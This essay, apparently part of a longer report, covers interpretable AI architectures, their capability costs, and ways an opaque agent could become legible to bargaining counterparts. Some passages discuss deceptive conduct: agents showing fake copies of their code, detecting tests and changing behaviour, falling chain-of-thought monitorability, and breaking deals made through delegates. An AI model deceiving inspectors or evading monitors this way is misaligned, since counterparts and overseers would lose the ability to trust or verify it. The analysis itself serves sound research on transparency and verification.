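Most of the programs are also short pieces of code with explicit rules, unlike a trained network. Critch and colleagues argue that the results on proofs may still extend to other kinds of reasoner. An agent would need to represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They expect very general reasoners to have these abilities. But DUPOC is safe from exploitation because its proof system never proves a falsehood, whereas a language model's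 judgement about another agent could be wrong. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and large networks, and hope that research into how networks work internally will help close it.

In the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, the agent that chose the strategy was Kimi-K2, a large trained network that is opaque to its opponent. The opponent could read only the Python program that Kimi-K2 had written for the current stage. That program had to play as written for ten rounds before Kimi-K2 could replace it. An opaque agent can therefore already use a legible delegate for a simple game, as long as someone else makes sure that the delegate plays. But the delegate's code reveals little about what the model will write next.

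## What a legible architecture costs in capability

Kimi-K2's programs were readable because a short piece of code is enough to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that negotiates for a company also has to read contracts, write messages and plan, and the systems that do this best are large trained networks. Several research groups have tried to make such networks readable by design, and have measured how much performance this loses or how much extra computation it takes. Their figures range from a few per cent to a thousandfold, and much of the difference comes from how much of the network each design makes readable.

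### Networks with most of their weights at zero

An ordinary network is hard to read partly because almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and takes part in many unrelated behaviours. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most of those connections removed. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They tightened the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. With so few connections, a network cannot easily spread one concept across many units, so single units tend to end up with recognisable functions.

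The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only that task's circuit, the model did much worse at the task, which is good evidence that it was using the circuit.

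One task is to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one unit detects opening quotation marks and another registers whether the mark is single or double. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The whole circuit has nine connections.

Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers saw that this average would shrink as the text grew longer, and predicted that a very long list would make the model close too few brackets. It did, and the same trick fooled ordinary models of similar ability. A counterpart in a negotiation would like to read an agent this well, since the researchers worked out from the agent's insides what it would do in a situation they had not yet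 tried. (They also found a way to make it fail, which its owner would like less.)

Each of these readings took a researcher about a day, and the researchers chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of those left in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

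Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the chips that run AI models are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Processing a whole block takes just as long when many of its numbers are zero, as they are in a sparse model. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion.

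Better software could reduce the penalty, but the researchers think networks with weights scattered like this will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, but enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to read.

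### Predictions that pass through named concepts

An approach that gives up less capability leaves most of the network unchanged and makes its last step readable. In a concept bottleneck model, the network scores the input on a list of concepts that people have named, and a simple formula turns those scores into an answer. A model that sorts letters might score each letter for "anger", "late delivery" and "request for a refund", and label it a complaint if a weighted sum of the scores is high enough. An inspector can read the scores and the weights.

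A concept bottleneck works well when the task is narrow. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) found that their models classified text about as accurately as ordinary ones, and sometimes more accurately, but they describe generating text as harder. According to a survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a strict bottleneck often loses accuracy because it discards any useful information that the chosen concepts do not cover. Designers can add a second channel to carry that information, but then the answer depends partly on information that no named concept describes.

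Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters, takes this compromise to a much larger scale. Guide Labs introduced it as the first model able to trace every piece of text it generates to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to its training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the details in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

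Guide Labs began by building a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents. It then labelled over a trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of a word. The main network processes text much as an ordinary model does and produces a list of numbers, h, from which it will choose a token. Before it chooses, a concept module splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

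Here k comes from the named concepts, u comes from concepts that the model found for itself and that have no names, and ε is whatever is left over. If w is the list of numbers that stands for a particular token, the token's score is

k·w + u·w + ε·w.

An inspector can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token, but a 200-token reply can still involve 32,000 separate contributions. A machine could check these one by one, but a person would need a summary.

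Madsen and colleagues define ε as h − k − u, so k, u and ε add up to h exactly, whatever k and u contain. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that the decomposition is informative, which depends on whether training has made the concepts meaningful and kept ε small. On average, concepts supply 0.876 of the total size of the contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 0.875, even though most of the score came from unnamed concepts.

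Engineers can change what Steerling-8B writes by strengthening or suppressing its concepts, so the concepts have some causal effect on its decisions. One user in a forum discussion titled *Steerling-8B* had worried that they might have none, and that training the model to match concept labels could merely make it look interpretable. A greater danger is leakage, where a concept carries more information than its label suggests. For example, a model rewarded for good predictions might use a concept labelled "insurance" to record something about the writer's mood as well. Guide Labs limited leakage early in training by replacing the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, but had to phase this out because no one supplies correct labels when the model is in use.

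The module also comes after the main network. It shows which concepts led to a word, but the layers that determine which concepts activate are as opaque as those of any other model.

The module that provides this partial view accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and Guide Labs estimates that it would make up under 1% in the largest models. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests, about 11% below the 57.8 mean for six ordinary models of similar size. Those models' averages ranged from 48.2 to 67.3.

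That gap is a poor measure of how much legibility reduces capability. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, which probably explains some of their lead. But Steerling learned from recent, carefully filtered text, which may have improved its results relative to older models. All seven are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

A fairer comparison comes from smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained on the same data with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They fitted curves to how quickly each kind improved with more computation. Adding the module shifted the curves only slightly, and they conclude that its penalty stays fixed as models grow. The models with concepts even seemed to improve a little faster, but they attribute this at least partly to a handicap in the smallest models, where the concept library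 made up most of the network (89% of it in a model of 10 million parameters). Their estimate of training computation also covers only running the network and its concept module, and leaves out labelling a trillion tokens.

### Mixtures of small specialised parts

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. An inspector can see which sub-networks were active, but learns little from this if each one handles many unrelated things. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, which divides the work much more finely. Each of its parts is a single feature, a pattern that ideally corresponds to one idea.

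The features form a hierarchy. The model scores a broad set of them, keeps the strongest, then scores only the features linked to those, and repeats this down the hierarchy. It passes only the few remaining features to the next block of processing, so an inspector who reads the list of active features knows everything that block receives. The attention layers, which move information between words, have no such restriction.

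Storing millions of possible features would normally take too much memory, so the ParityTransformer calculates each one from its number in the list when needed. This makes the design practical, but training still takes much more compute. The largest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 6.7 times as much training text as an ordinary model of the same size to predict text equally well (20 billion tokens rather than 3 billion). It also took 1.22 times as long to process each token, so training took about 8 times as much compute overall. The same calculation gives nearly 14 times for a version with about 200 million parameters. Mack and colleagues quote a range of 8 to 14 times for the larger size, but their measurements for it fall at the lower end.

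Even the larger model is weak by current standards. It picked the right ending for a short passage from four options 38.5% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the ordinary model and 25% for guessing. Researchers could intervene in it precisely, reversing its answers on three small language tasks by editing fewer features than they needed with a tool that finds features in an ordinary model after training. But its features did worse than that tool's on an automated test of how easy they are to explain in words.

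Designers can also choose how separate to keep a model's parts. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a model that keeps information about individual words apart from information about their context, with adjustable limits on how far the components that move information between words can mix their results. In a model with 29 million parameters, full separation raised loss, the usual measure of prediction error, on new text by 8% compared with an ordinary model. Allowing a little simple communication between the components reduced the increase to 2.5%.

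| Design | Size tested | Trained on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse network (Gao and colleagues) | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Python code | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, in training and in use |
| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | general text, mathematics and code | 4% of parameters, plus labelling; about 11% below the average of models trained with more computation |
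| ParityTransformer (Mack and colleagues) | 1.3 billion parameters | web text | about 8 times the computation in training |
| Dual-Stream Transformer (Kerce and Fox) | 29 million parameters | text | prediction loss 2.5% to 8% worse |

In every row, the design's own developers measured how much capability it lost. A percentage of prediction loss is not directly comparable to a percentage of test score, and neither is directly comparable to a percentage of an agent's earnings. Still, the designs that lose the least capability leave the most hidden. Steerling's concept module makes only the last step before the model chooses a word legible, while the weight-sparse networks make nearly everything legible.

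### Decision trees, programs and Rudin's argument

The most readable designs write an agent's policy, the rule that tells it what to do in each situation, as a decision tree instead of a network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In the dispute over a prize of 100, the strong B accepts any offer of 50 or more, so its tree needs only one question, whether the offer is at least 50. Anyone who reads the tree can see that B's reservation value is 50.

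Decision trees quickly become unmanageable as decisions get more complicated. A tree that tests ten yes-or-no facts on every path has 1,024 endings, and one that tests thirty has more than a billion. Most decisions do not require testing every fact on every path, but some do, such as when an agent should act only if an even number of conditions hold.

A program can count the conditions in a few lines, so programs stay compact where trees do not. They can also be much harder to analyse than they look, as Critch and colleagues discovered when they misjudged their own short program for avoiding exploitation. And nobody knows how to write by hand a program that negotiates in ordinary language as well as a trained model does. (Researchers have also tried to extract trees and programs from networks after training.)

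The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that such simplicity often doesn't reduce accuracy. She reasoned that when a great many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably simple enough to understand. A developer who settles for a black box may not have looked for a simpler model. Leskelä hesitated to extend this kind of reasoning to general intelligence.

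Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin describes a list of three short rules, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Anyone can check the rules by hand, and a defendant can point out if a clerk has entered the wrong age.

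The usual objection is that this argument suits prediction from structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning). Whoever decided to record "age" and "previous offences" has already done much of the work of understanding the problem. A negotiating agent starts with emails, contracts and an unfinished conversation. Rudin's claim about performance was strongest for structured data, although she also described readable models that classify images by comparing parts of them with typical examples. Those models still make one prediction at a time, whereas an agent makes a long series of decisions, and an opponent may look for situations where the agent does badly.

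The measurements on language models support the objection, at least for now. If good, readable language models were common, researchers should not need 8 or 100 times the computation to find one. Such models may still exist, and current training methods may be bad at finding them. Rudin herself warned that interpretable models can take a lot of effort and computation to build.

Her argument may still apply to one important part of bargaining, which is calculating the least an agent's owner should accept, or the reservation value. Suppose a lawsuit is worth 100 if the owner wins, and a trial would cost the owner 10. If the chance of winning is p, the reservation value is 100p − 10. The agent could estimate p with a short list of rules based on the court's past decisions, which are structured data. If the rules give 60%, the reservation value is 50, and the other side can check every step.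 An ordinary language model could still read the documents and write the messages. The other side would then need some assurance that this model actually uses the rules, which is the difficulty Leskelä raised about inspecting an agent one module at a time.

### Written reasoning as partial legibility

Leading language models already write a readable chain of thought before they act. A counterpart who could see this text might read that an agent will accept anything above 50 but plans to open by asking for 80. This is by far the easiest kind of legibility to provide, because the text is in ordinary language and no one has to redesign the network.

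A chain of thought makes a model only partly legible. Madsen and colleagues point out that it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the computation behind the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability, how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning, had fallen in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

The loss of capability from keeping reasoning readable may not stay small either. If models come to perform better when they reason without writing anything down, a developer who insists on written reasoning will give up that advantage, and its size could change with each new generation of models.

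### What a bargainer could learn

People who design interpretable language models want to know why a model produced a particular piece of text, so that they can correct its mistakes or prevent harmful output. They have mostly not been trying to reveal goals or reservation values.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of the concepts the model learned without being taught, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and typing errors. The discoveries are impressive, but these concepts describe text, and knowing that all three are active would not help anyone make an offer. Even a concept labelled "refusing an offer" would show only that the agent was refusing the current one. To find the agent's limit, the counterpart would have to keep changing the offer and watching the response, much as it would with a black box.

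Circuits are more promising in principle. The bracket-closing circuit includes a component that compares the estimated depth of a list with a threshold and gives different outputs above and below it. An agent that accepts offers above 50 might contain a similar component, and a reader who found it could learn the agent's reservation value from it. But understanding the bracket circuit took a day's work, in a model that did little except complete Python code. No one has shown that an agent's willingness to settle a complicated dispute depends on such a compact circuit.

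Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or the pursuit of goals, which would take less work than explaining the whole model. For bargaining, that behaviour might be how the agent responds to offers and threats. This is only a proposal so far, and a counterpart would want to know that the two models still behaved alike in disputes outside the training examples.

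In many current agents, the limit is in the instructions rather than the weights. One owner might instruct a language model not to sell a car for less than £8,000, while another might give the same model a limit of £6,000. Someone who understood every weight but had not seen the instructions would know how the model follows a limit, but not what the limit is. If the counterpart could see the instructions, it would mainly need to know whether the model obeys them.

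Steerling can trace its output to the prompt, which could help here. For each token in the prompt, the model estimates how the output changes as that token goes from hidden to visible. It was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so unlike ordinary language models, it has learned to represent a missing word. If the agent refused £7,500, an inspector could see whether the £8,000 figure had influenced the refusal. A strong influence would be useful evidence that the limit was real, though the agent might still give way later under pressure.

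Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a search for similar text rather than a measure of what caused the output. A buyer would learn very little about this seller from a passage about selling cars.

Hand-written programs and trees are therefore the only designs here that reliably show a reservation value, because a person wrote it into them. A program that gets its estimate of the car's value from an opaque network and accepts any offer above it is readable only up to the network call.

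### How many disputes would pay for it

An agent's owner will want to know whether legibility earns back what it costs. Suppose an agent has an income of Y in each period and loses a share c of it because of its design. Legibility lets it avoid n conflicts per period, and it keeps s of the saving from each. It gains only if

ns > cY.

If the agent's income is 100 per period, its legible design costs it 3% of that, and it keeps 5 from each conflict avoided, it gains only when legibility prevents more than 0.6 conflicts per period, or three in every five periods. Disputes that would have ended peacefully anyway don't count, so if half of the agent's disputes are of that kind, it needs to face more than 1.2 disputes per period to gain.

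| Income lost to the design | Agent keeps 5 per conflict avoided | Agent keeps 1 | Agent keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | never gains |
| 3% | 0.6 | 3 | never gains |
| 10% | 2 | 10 | never gains |
| 30% | 6 | 30 | never gains |

The case in the last column can occur. In the dispute over a prize of 100, A made the final offer and kept the whole saving of 20. In that position, B would never recover the cost of its legible design, no matter how many disputes it had.

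If each avoided fight saves the two sides a total of 20, a design that costs 3 is worthwhile for them jointly once it prevents more than 0.15 fights per period. An agent that keeps only 5 of each saving has no reason to adopt the design until it prevents at least 0.6. Between those two rates, the agent will stay opaque unless the other side covers part of the cost, even though legibility would save more than it costs.

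The same formula applies to extra computation. Suppose the agent spends 2 of its 100 on computation. A design that adds 4% to that bill costs it 0.08, so it breaks even by preventing about one conflict every 60 periods. If the bill becomes 8 times as large, the agent pays an extra 14 and has to prevent 2.8 conflicts per period. If it becomes 100 times as large, the extra cost is 198, nearly twice the agent's income.

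This makes weight-sparse networks impractical for almost any commercial negotiator, because their penalty applies every time the agent runs. The ParityTransformer's factor of 8 is less serious than it looks, because it is a training cost that a developer pays once and can spread over every copy it sells. The time per token, which was 22% higher in training, is a better guide to what each copy would cost to run.

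The effect of lost performance on income is harder to estimate. An agent that scores 11% lower on general tests might earn just as much if its job is easy, or nothing if customers always choose the best agent available. Losses also compound when agents reinvest what they earn. If an agent starts with the same resources as a rival but grows them by a factor 3% smaller in every period, it will have about 74% as much as the rival after ten periods, assuming legibility brings no savings. Dai's argument that readable agents would win out because they coordinate better requires savings large enough to make up for these losses.

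An owner could reduce the cost by making only the negotiator legible. If a tenth of the agent's income comes from bargaining, a design that loses 3% of that tenth costs 0.3 per period, which the owner would recover by avoiding about one conflict every 17 periods. But, as with Leskelä's delegates, the counterpart would still have to trust the opaque system that carries out the deal.

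## Whether an opaque agent could rebuild itself as a legible one

Steerling and the weight-sparse networks are readable because their developers trained them that way from the start. An agent that is already opaque has the harder task of transferring its knowledge and goals to a new design. Freeman's procedure, in which a readable successor takes over the agent's resources, relies on the agent being able to do this.

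An opaque agent might make its bargaining legible in four ways. It could train a successor with a readable design by showing it what to do, or translate its own network into an explicit program. It could write a replacement in ordinary code, one piece at a time, as a 2024 proposal called constructability recommends. Or it could stay opaque and hand the negotiation to a short, readable program with the power to bind the agent. Nearly all the evidence on the first three comes from researchers working on small networks that took no part in their own conversion.

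### Training a readable successor

An agent can teach a successor without understanding itself, because it only has to show what it would do. Researchers call this policy distillation. The trained network is the teacher, and the student is something simpler, such as a decision tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe a procedure with these steps:

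1. The teacher acts, and the researchers record each situation it meets and what it does there.
2. They fit a student to those records.
3. The student acts, and for every situation it reaches, the teacher supplies the action that it would have taken.
4. The researchers add these answers to the records, fit a new student and go back to step 3.

Stopping after step 2 is quicker, but it produced worse students on simple control tasks and simulated robots. A small mistake soon leads a student into situations the teacher never encountered, which the records don't cover. For example, if the teacher always settles within three offers, the records don't show what to do when a student mishandles the third and bargaining continues to a fourth.

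Kohler and colleagues made roughly 40,000 students, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. On simple tasks, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, the students almost always did as well as their teachers. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse on average. No type of student did best on every task, although trees tended to do best on the Atari games. On Atari, the students received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture, so they did not have to learn to recognize objects in an image.

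How closely a student matches the original network can depend heavily on the form of its inputs. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used decision trees to copy the networks of simulated drones that search for targets together and send each other messages. A tree given only the drone's raw readings chose the same action as the network 78.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 97.9% when the researchers gave it 50 features they had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Much of what the tree needed therefore came from people who understood the task. For a negotiator, useful features might include the size of the other side's last concession, but somebody would have to know which features the agent relies on.

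Each of the drones' trees has about 1,800 questions, so a person who spent a minute on each question would need 30 hours to read one tree. Following a single decision takes at most 15 questions, so a counterpart could quickly find out how the agent will answer one offer. But finding the lowest offer the agent would ever accept might mean reading most of the tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes pruning such trees in stages, which lets an inspector follow how the large tree became the small one.

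A machine can also check a tree without anyone reading it. Farooq and Iqbal translated theirs for a model checker, a program that calculates how likely specified events are. It calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision. When they simulated the original networks, the results for the safety properties differed from the model checker's by less than 0.6 percentage points. A counterpart might use the same method to estimate how likely an agent is to walk out of talks. But the drones operate on a 20-by-20 grid with fixed rules, and nobody has a comparable model of a commercial dispute.

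In the same study, drones limited to a fixed set of messages were easier to copy than drones that sent continuous signals, by about 12 to 14 percentage points. A negotiator that chooses from a list of standard offers would probably be easier to copy than one that writes its own.

### Extracting a program from the network

A student model may behave like its teacher for quite different reasons. Program extraction instead derives a program from the network's own workings. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and keep a running memory.

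They first searched for the smallest network that could do a task perfectly, then rewrote its weights in a simpler form that behaves the same way. Next, they examined the values in its memory. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, these values fell into four tight clusters, as they would if the memory held two yes-or-no facts. They labelled each cluster, wrote the network's behaviour as a table showing which state follows which, and used a search to find the shortest formula that reproduced the table. The resulting Python program adds two digits and carries the one, much as people do on paper.

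This worked for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when noise in the memory put a few wrong entries in the table, and when the network stored a quantity on a continuous scale, as it did to find the most common number in a list. A reservation value may well be such a quantity. Michaud and colleagues thought they could probably fix both problems. But no agent negotiates perfectly, and they had left out every task that the network did not learn perfectly.

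By 2026 researchers could do something similar with transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite the network as an equivalent program, then remove every part that makes little difference to the output. For one small transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

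A conversion counts as a success if some short program gives the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The networks trained on short inputs and were tested on inputs up to about three times as long. Those that coped with the longer inputs yielded programs for all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. Extraction failed on all six tasks where the networks did not cope. This suggests that a network can become a short program if it has learned a general rule, but not if it relies on a collection of shortcuts.

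Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular jobs. Working out a reservation value from the cost of a fight and the odds of winning could be one such job.

Some researchers make extraction easier by changing the network first. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a specially designed "Discrete Transformer". An agent with an ordinary network would have to retrain itself as a Discrete Transformer before it could use the method.

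Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, scaled to models of 3 billion parameters by converting only attention heads into code. These heads determine which earlier words a model draws on as it processes each new one. They gave a language model examples of the words each head selected and asked it to write a Python function that would select the same ones. Producing 1,664 functions for four models cost about $150.

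They then replaced heads in the working models with the functions. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at least 16%. Replacing 30 to 40% did little harm to the models' answers on multiple-choice tests, partly because some of those heads did very little to begin with. In one of the models, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them. The functions also describe only which words a head attends to. What the head does with those words still depends on learned weights, as does all the processing between one set of heads and the next.

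### Writing a replacement in plain code

In constructability, language models write the new agent as ordinary software, so nobody has to translate the old network. People or other AI systems review and test each addition before accepting it. Small networks can still do jobs such as recognising images, if reviewers understand them well. Its proposers tried this on a detector for one kind of flower, with separate small networks for the petals and the centre. The detector was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary network and 50% for guessing.

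AI systems have become much better at writing software since then. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write programs that play video games, without training any network. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an early program scored 387. It never missed the ball, but the ball had started repeating the same path. Codex detected this in a replay and added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly when the program hasn't scored for a while. After several more such repairs, the program reached the maximum score of 864.

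Weng then set Codex to work on 57 Atari games with no human guidance. After almost 10 million steps of play, its programs had a median score of 0.81 when playing from screen images, where 1 is the human benchmark. Two standard methods for training networks reached 0.88 and 0.92. The comparison leaves out the computation Codex used, and Codex wrote the experiment reports, so an independent repetition would be useful.

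The programs did badly in games that need long-range planning. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best one scored 400 points by replaying a fixed series of 86 moves, which would fail if anything changed. Weng also cannot imagine a coding agent writing pure Python that recognises photographs as well as neural networks do. He warns that if the coding agent keeps adding rules without simplifying them, even plain code becomes too tangled to read easily, and people are afraid to change it.

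A more basic difficulty for an agent that wants to rebuild itself is that what it already knows would help only as far as it could put that knowledge into words or code. Codex learned each game by playing it and studying the replays, not by finding out what its own weights contained about Breakout and writing that down. An agent could similarly rebuild its bargaining skill by practising against simulated opponents.

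Rebuilding an opaque agent as a legible one is harder than porting software, which means rewriting a program in another language. Programmers porting software start from code that sets out what each part does, and they can compare each new part with the old one. Anyone with a copy of an opaque agent can run it and compare its responses with those of the new agent, but it has no readable code to translate. Somebody would have to work out how its knowledge divides into parts, and it may not divide cleanly.

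### What a successor might lose

An agent that writes a replacement has to know its own goals, and training does not ensure that it does. One form of distillation gives extra weight to situations where the wrong action would be much worse than the right one. To use it, Kohler and colleagues needed the teacher's estimate of how good each action was, but agents trained with PPO, a very common method, do not compute one. Such an agent can choose well without any record of how much better its choice is than the alternatives. This is a serious problem in negotiation, because a reservation value depends on how much the agent prefers one outcome to another.

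An opaque agent could try to infer its goals from its past choices, but the same choices often fit several goals. Suppose a purchasing agent has always picked the cheapest supplier, who was also the fastest. A successor that cares only about price and one that cares only about speed would both match its entire record. The two would first choose differently when the cheapest supplier was not the fastest, and by then the old agent might have shut down.

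High average agreement is weak evidence that the successor has kept the agent's aims. If one decision in fifty concerns a serious dispute, a successor could agree with the old agent 98% of the time and get every dispute wrong. The agent would do better to list the results it cares about most and compare how often it and its successor bring them about, as Farooq and Iqbal did for collisions. This comparison can only catch changes in the results the agent listed.

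How much change an agent should tolerate depends on how often it would otherwise fight. In Fearon's dispute over $100, each side can expect $30 from a fight and, say, $50 from a settlement. If an opaque agent fights with probability f, it can expect 50 − 20f. Suppose that its legible successor always settles, but that its aims have shifted, so the old agent values what it achieves at only a share r of the full amount. Replacement is then worth 50r, and it pays when

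r > 1 − 0.4f.

An agent that expects to fight half the time should accept a successor that preserves more than 80% of the value. If it expects to fight one time in ten, the successor has to preserve more than 96%. Both thresholds would be higher if the successor will also make all the agent's other decisions, because the loss would then extend to business that was never in dispute.

An agent could also lose knowledge when it rebuilds itself. If its bargaining skill consists mostly of shortcuts, the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that no short program will reproduce it. A complete translation would keep every shortcut, but a program of 16 million lines is no easier to read than the original network. The agent could leave the shortcuts in an opaque module and make the rest readable, but the counterpart would still have to judge a module it cannot read.

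Kohler and colleagues limited each of their distillation experiments to four hours on ordinary processors, which is encouraging, but the tasks were tiny. To move a leading language model into a readable design, its developer would have to train a new model of similar size, possibly using several times the computation. Clifton's concern that a rival will pull ahead in the meantime therefore still applies to a full replacement.

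### Handing the negotiation to a readable delegate

An agent can avoid most of these losses by converting only what it needs for one negotiation. It decides what terms it would accept, writes a short program that makes and answers offers on those terms, and gives the program authority to sign. The counterpart reads the program instead of the agent. Kimi-K2 has done the writing step, producing Python programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

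In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well such programs play. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs to play 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, where a good player spots patterns in the other side's moves. In each round, Gemini wrote a program to beat the current best mixture of programs from a growing collection, revised it if it lost, and added it to the collection. After 20 rounds, the researchers played the resulting mixture against 43 programs, mostly entries in past competitions.

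| Player | Average winnings | Worst loss to one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's programs, revised after losing | 160 | 38 |
| Gemini's programs, improved by evolutionary search | 51 | 25 |
| Language model choosing each move itself (Gemma 3) | 193 | 67 |
| Networks trained by playing | −109 | 423 |

The readable programs won less on average than the language model that chose its own moves, but they were harder to exploit. Gemini wrote the programs and a different, smaller model played directly, so the comparison does not show what an agent gives up by delegating to a program. Rock-paper-scissors also leaves nothing to negotiate, because one side's gain is always the other's loss.

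A delegate also reveals only what its author chose to put in it. In the dispute over a prize of 100, a strong B would have its delegate fight unless A offers at least 50. A weak B could submit the same program. If A gives in and offers 50, the weak B gets five times the 10 it would have settled for. If A fights, the weak B can expect 10, which is all A would have offered it anyway, so it loses nothing by copying.

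A knows this, but it learns nothing about B's strength from the program. If q is again the chance that B is strong, A can expect 70 − 40q from a fight, which is more than 50 whenever q is below one half. In that range A fights both kinds of B. Without delegates it would have offered 10 and only a strong B would have fought, so delegates make a fight more likely. When q is between one half and two thirds, delegates help, because A offers 50 instead of offering 10 and risking a fight with a strong B. A delegate makes B's demand believable, but whether that prevents a fight depends on how likely A already thought B was to be strong.

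The counterpart also needs to know that the agent behind the delegate will respect the deal. This question did not arise in the experiments with Gemini and Kimi-K2, because only the programs could make moves. Outside a game, an opaque agent could let its delegate sign a treaty and then attack, or have a second program make a conflicting deal elsewhere.

This matters least when the delegate can complete the bargain by itself. If a seller's delegate holds the title to a car and releases it on receiving £8,000, the seller has nothing left to withhold. By handing over the car, the seller has in effect carried out Freeman's procedure for a single asset. The rest of its resources can stay under its own opaque control because the deal does not depend on them.

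Promises about later conduct are harder to secure. The delegate could hold a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the deal, perhaps on one of the cryptographic systems that Sun, Crapis and colleagues describe. Suppose a breach would gain the agent G, and others would detect it with probability m. The deposit D deters the breach only if

mD > G.

If a breach gains an agent 30 and goes unnoticed half the time, the deposit has to exceed 60 to deter it. The agent may not have that much to spare, and if the breach destroys its counterpart or whoever holds the deposit, there may be nobody left to collect.

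Instead of relying on a deposit, the agent could route all its payments and commands through the delegate, a readable program that blocks anything the deal forbids. This is practical for a bank account, where forbidden payments are easy to describe. It is much less practical for a promise not to prepare for war, because the program would have to detect preparations however the agent disguised them. The counterpart would also have to establish that the agent has no other accounts, no copies of itself and no friends willing to act for it, none of which it could learn from the delegate's code.

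## Whether a counterpart can trust what it inspects

Suppose A says it has rebuilt itself as a legible agent and invites B to read its program. B could understand every line and still be wrong about A. A might run a different program from the one it showed, or the program might contain something that B misses. A might also have made earlier arrangements that don't appear in the program.

### Telling a true copy from a fake

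In a post on when AGIs would engage in conflict, Clifton gives as one reason for optimism that agents could copy themselves and let others examine the copies. A reader asked how anyone would know a copy was genuine. One co-author replied that this was an important question, and knew of no work on program games that explains how an agent could get good evidence that it has the other's actual code. Clifton and his co-authors had assumed that AGIs might solve the problem in some way people cannot foresee. But AGIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other, and the co-author who replied did not know which ability would grow faster.

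Another reader suggested that B could examine the memory of the device A is communicating from. That would rule out a simple swap, but the program on the device might be a modified copy controlled by a more powerful original. B might have to track every copy of A, including any that stay offline until a certain date. If B instead runs the copy to see what it does, the copy may detect the test and change its behaviour.

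A third party could run A on its own server and issue a digital signature confirming which program is running. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. A must not have access to the key, or it could sign a false statement. B would also have to trust the third party, and would learn only what is running on that one server.

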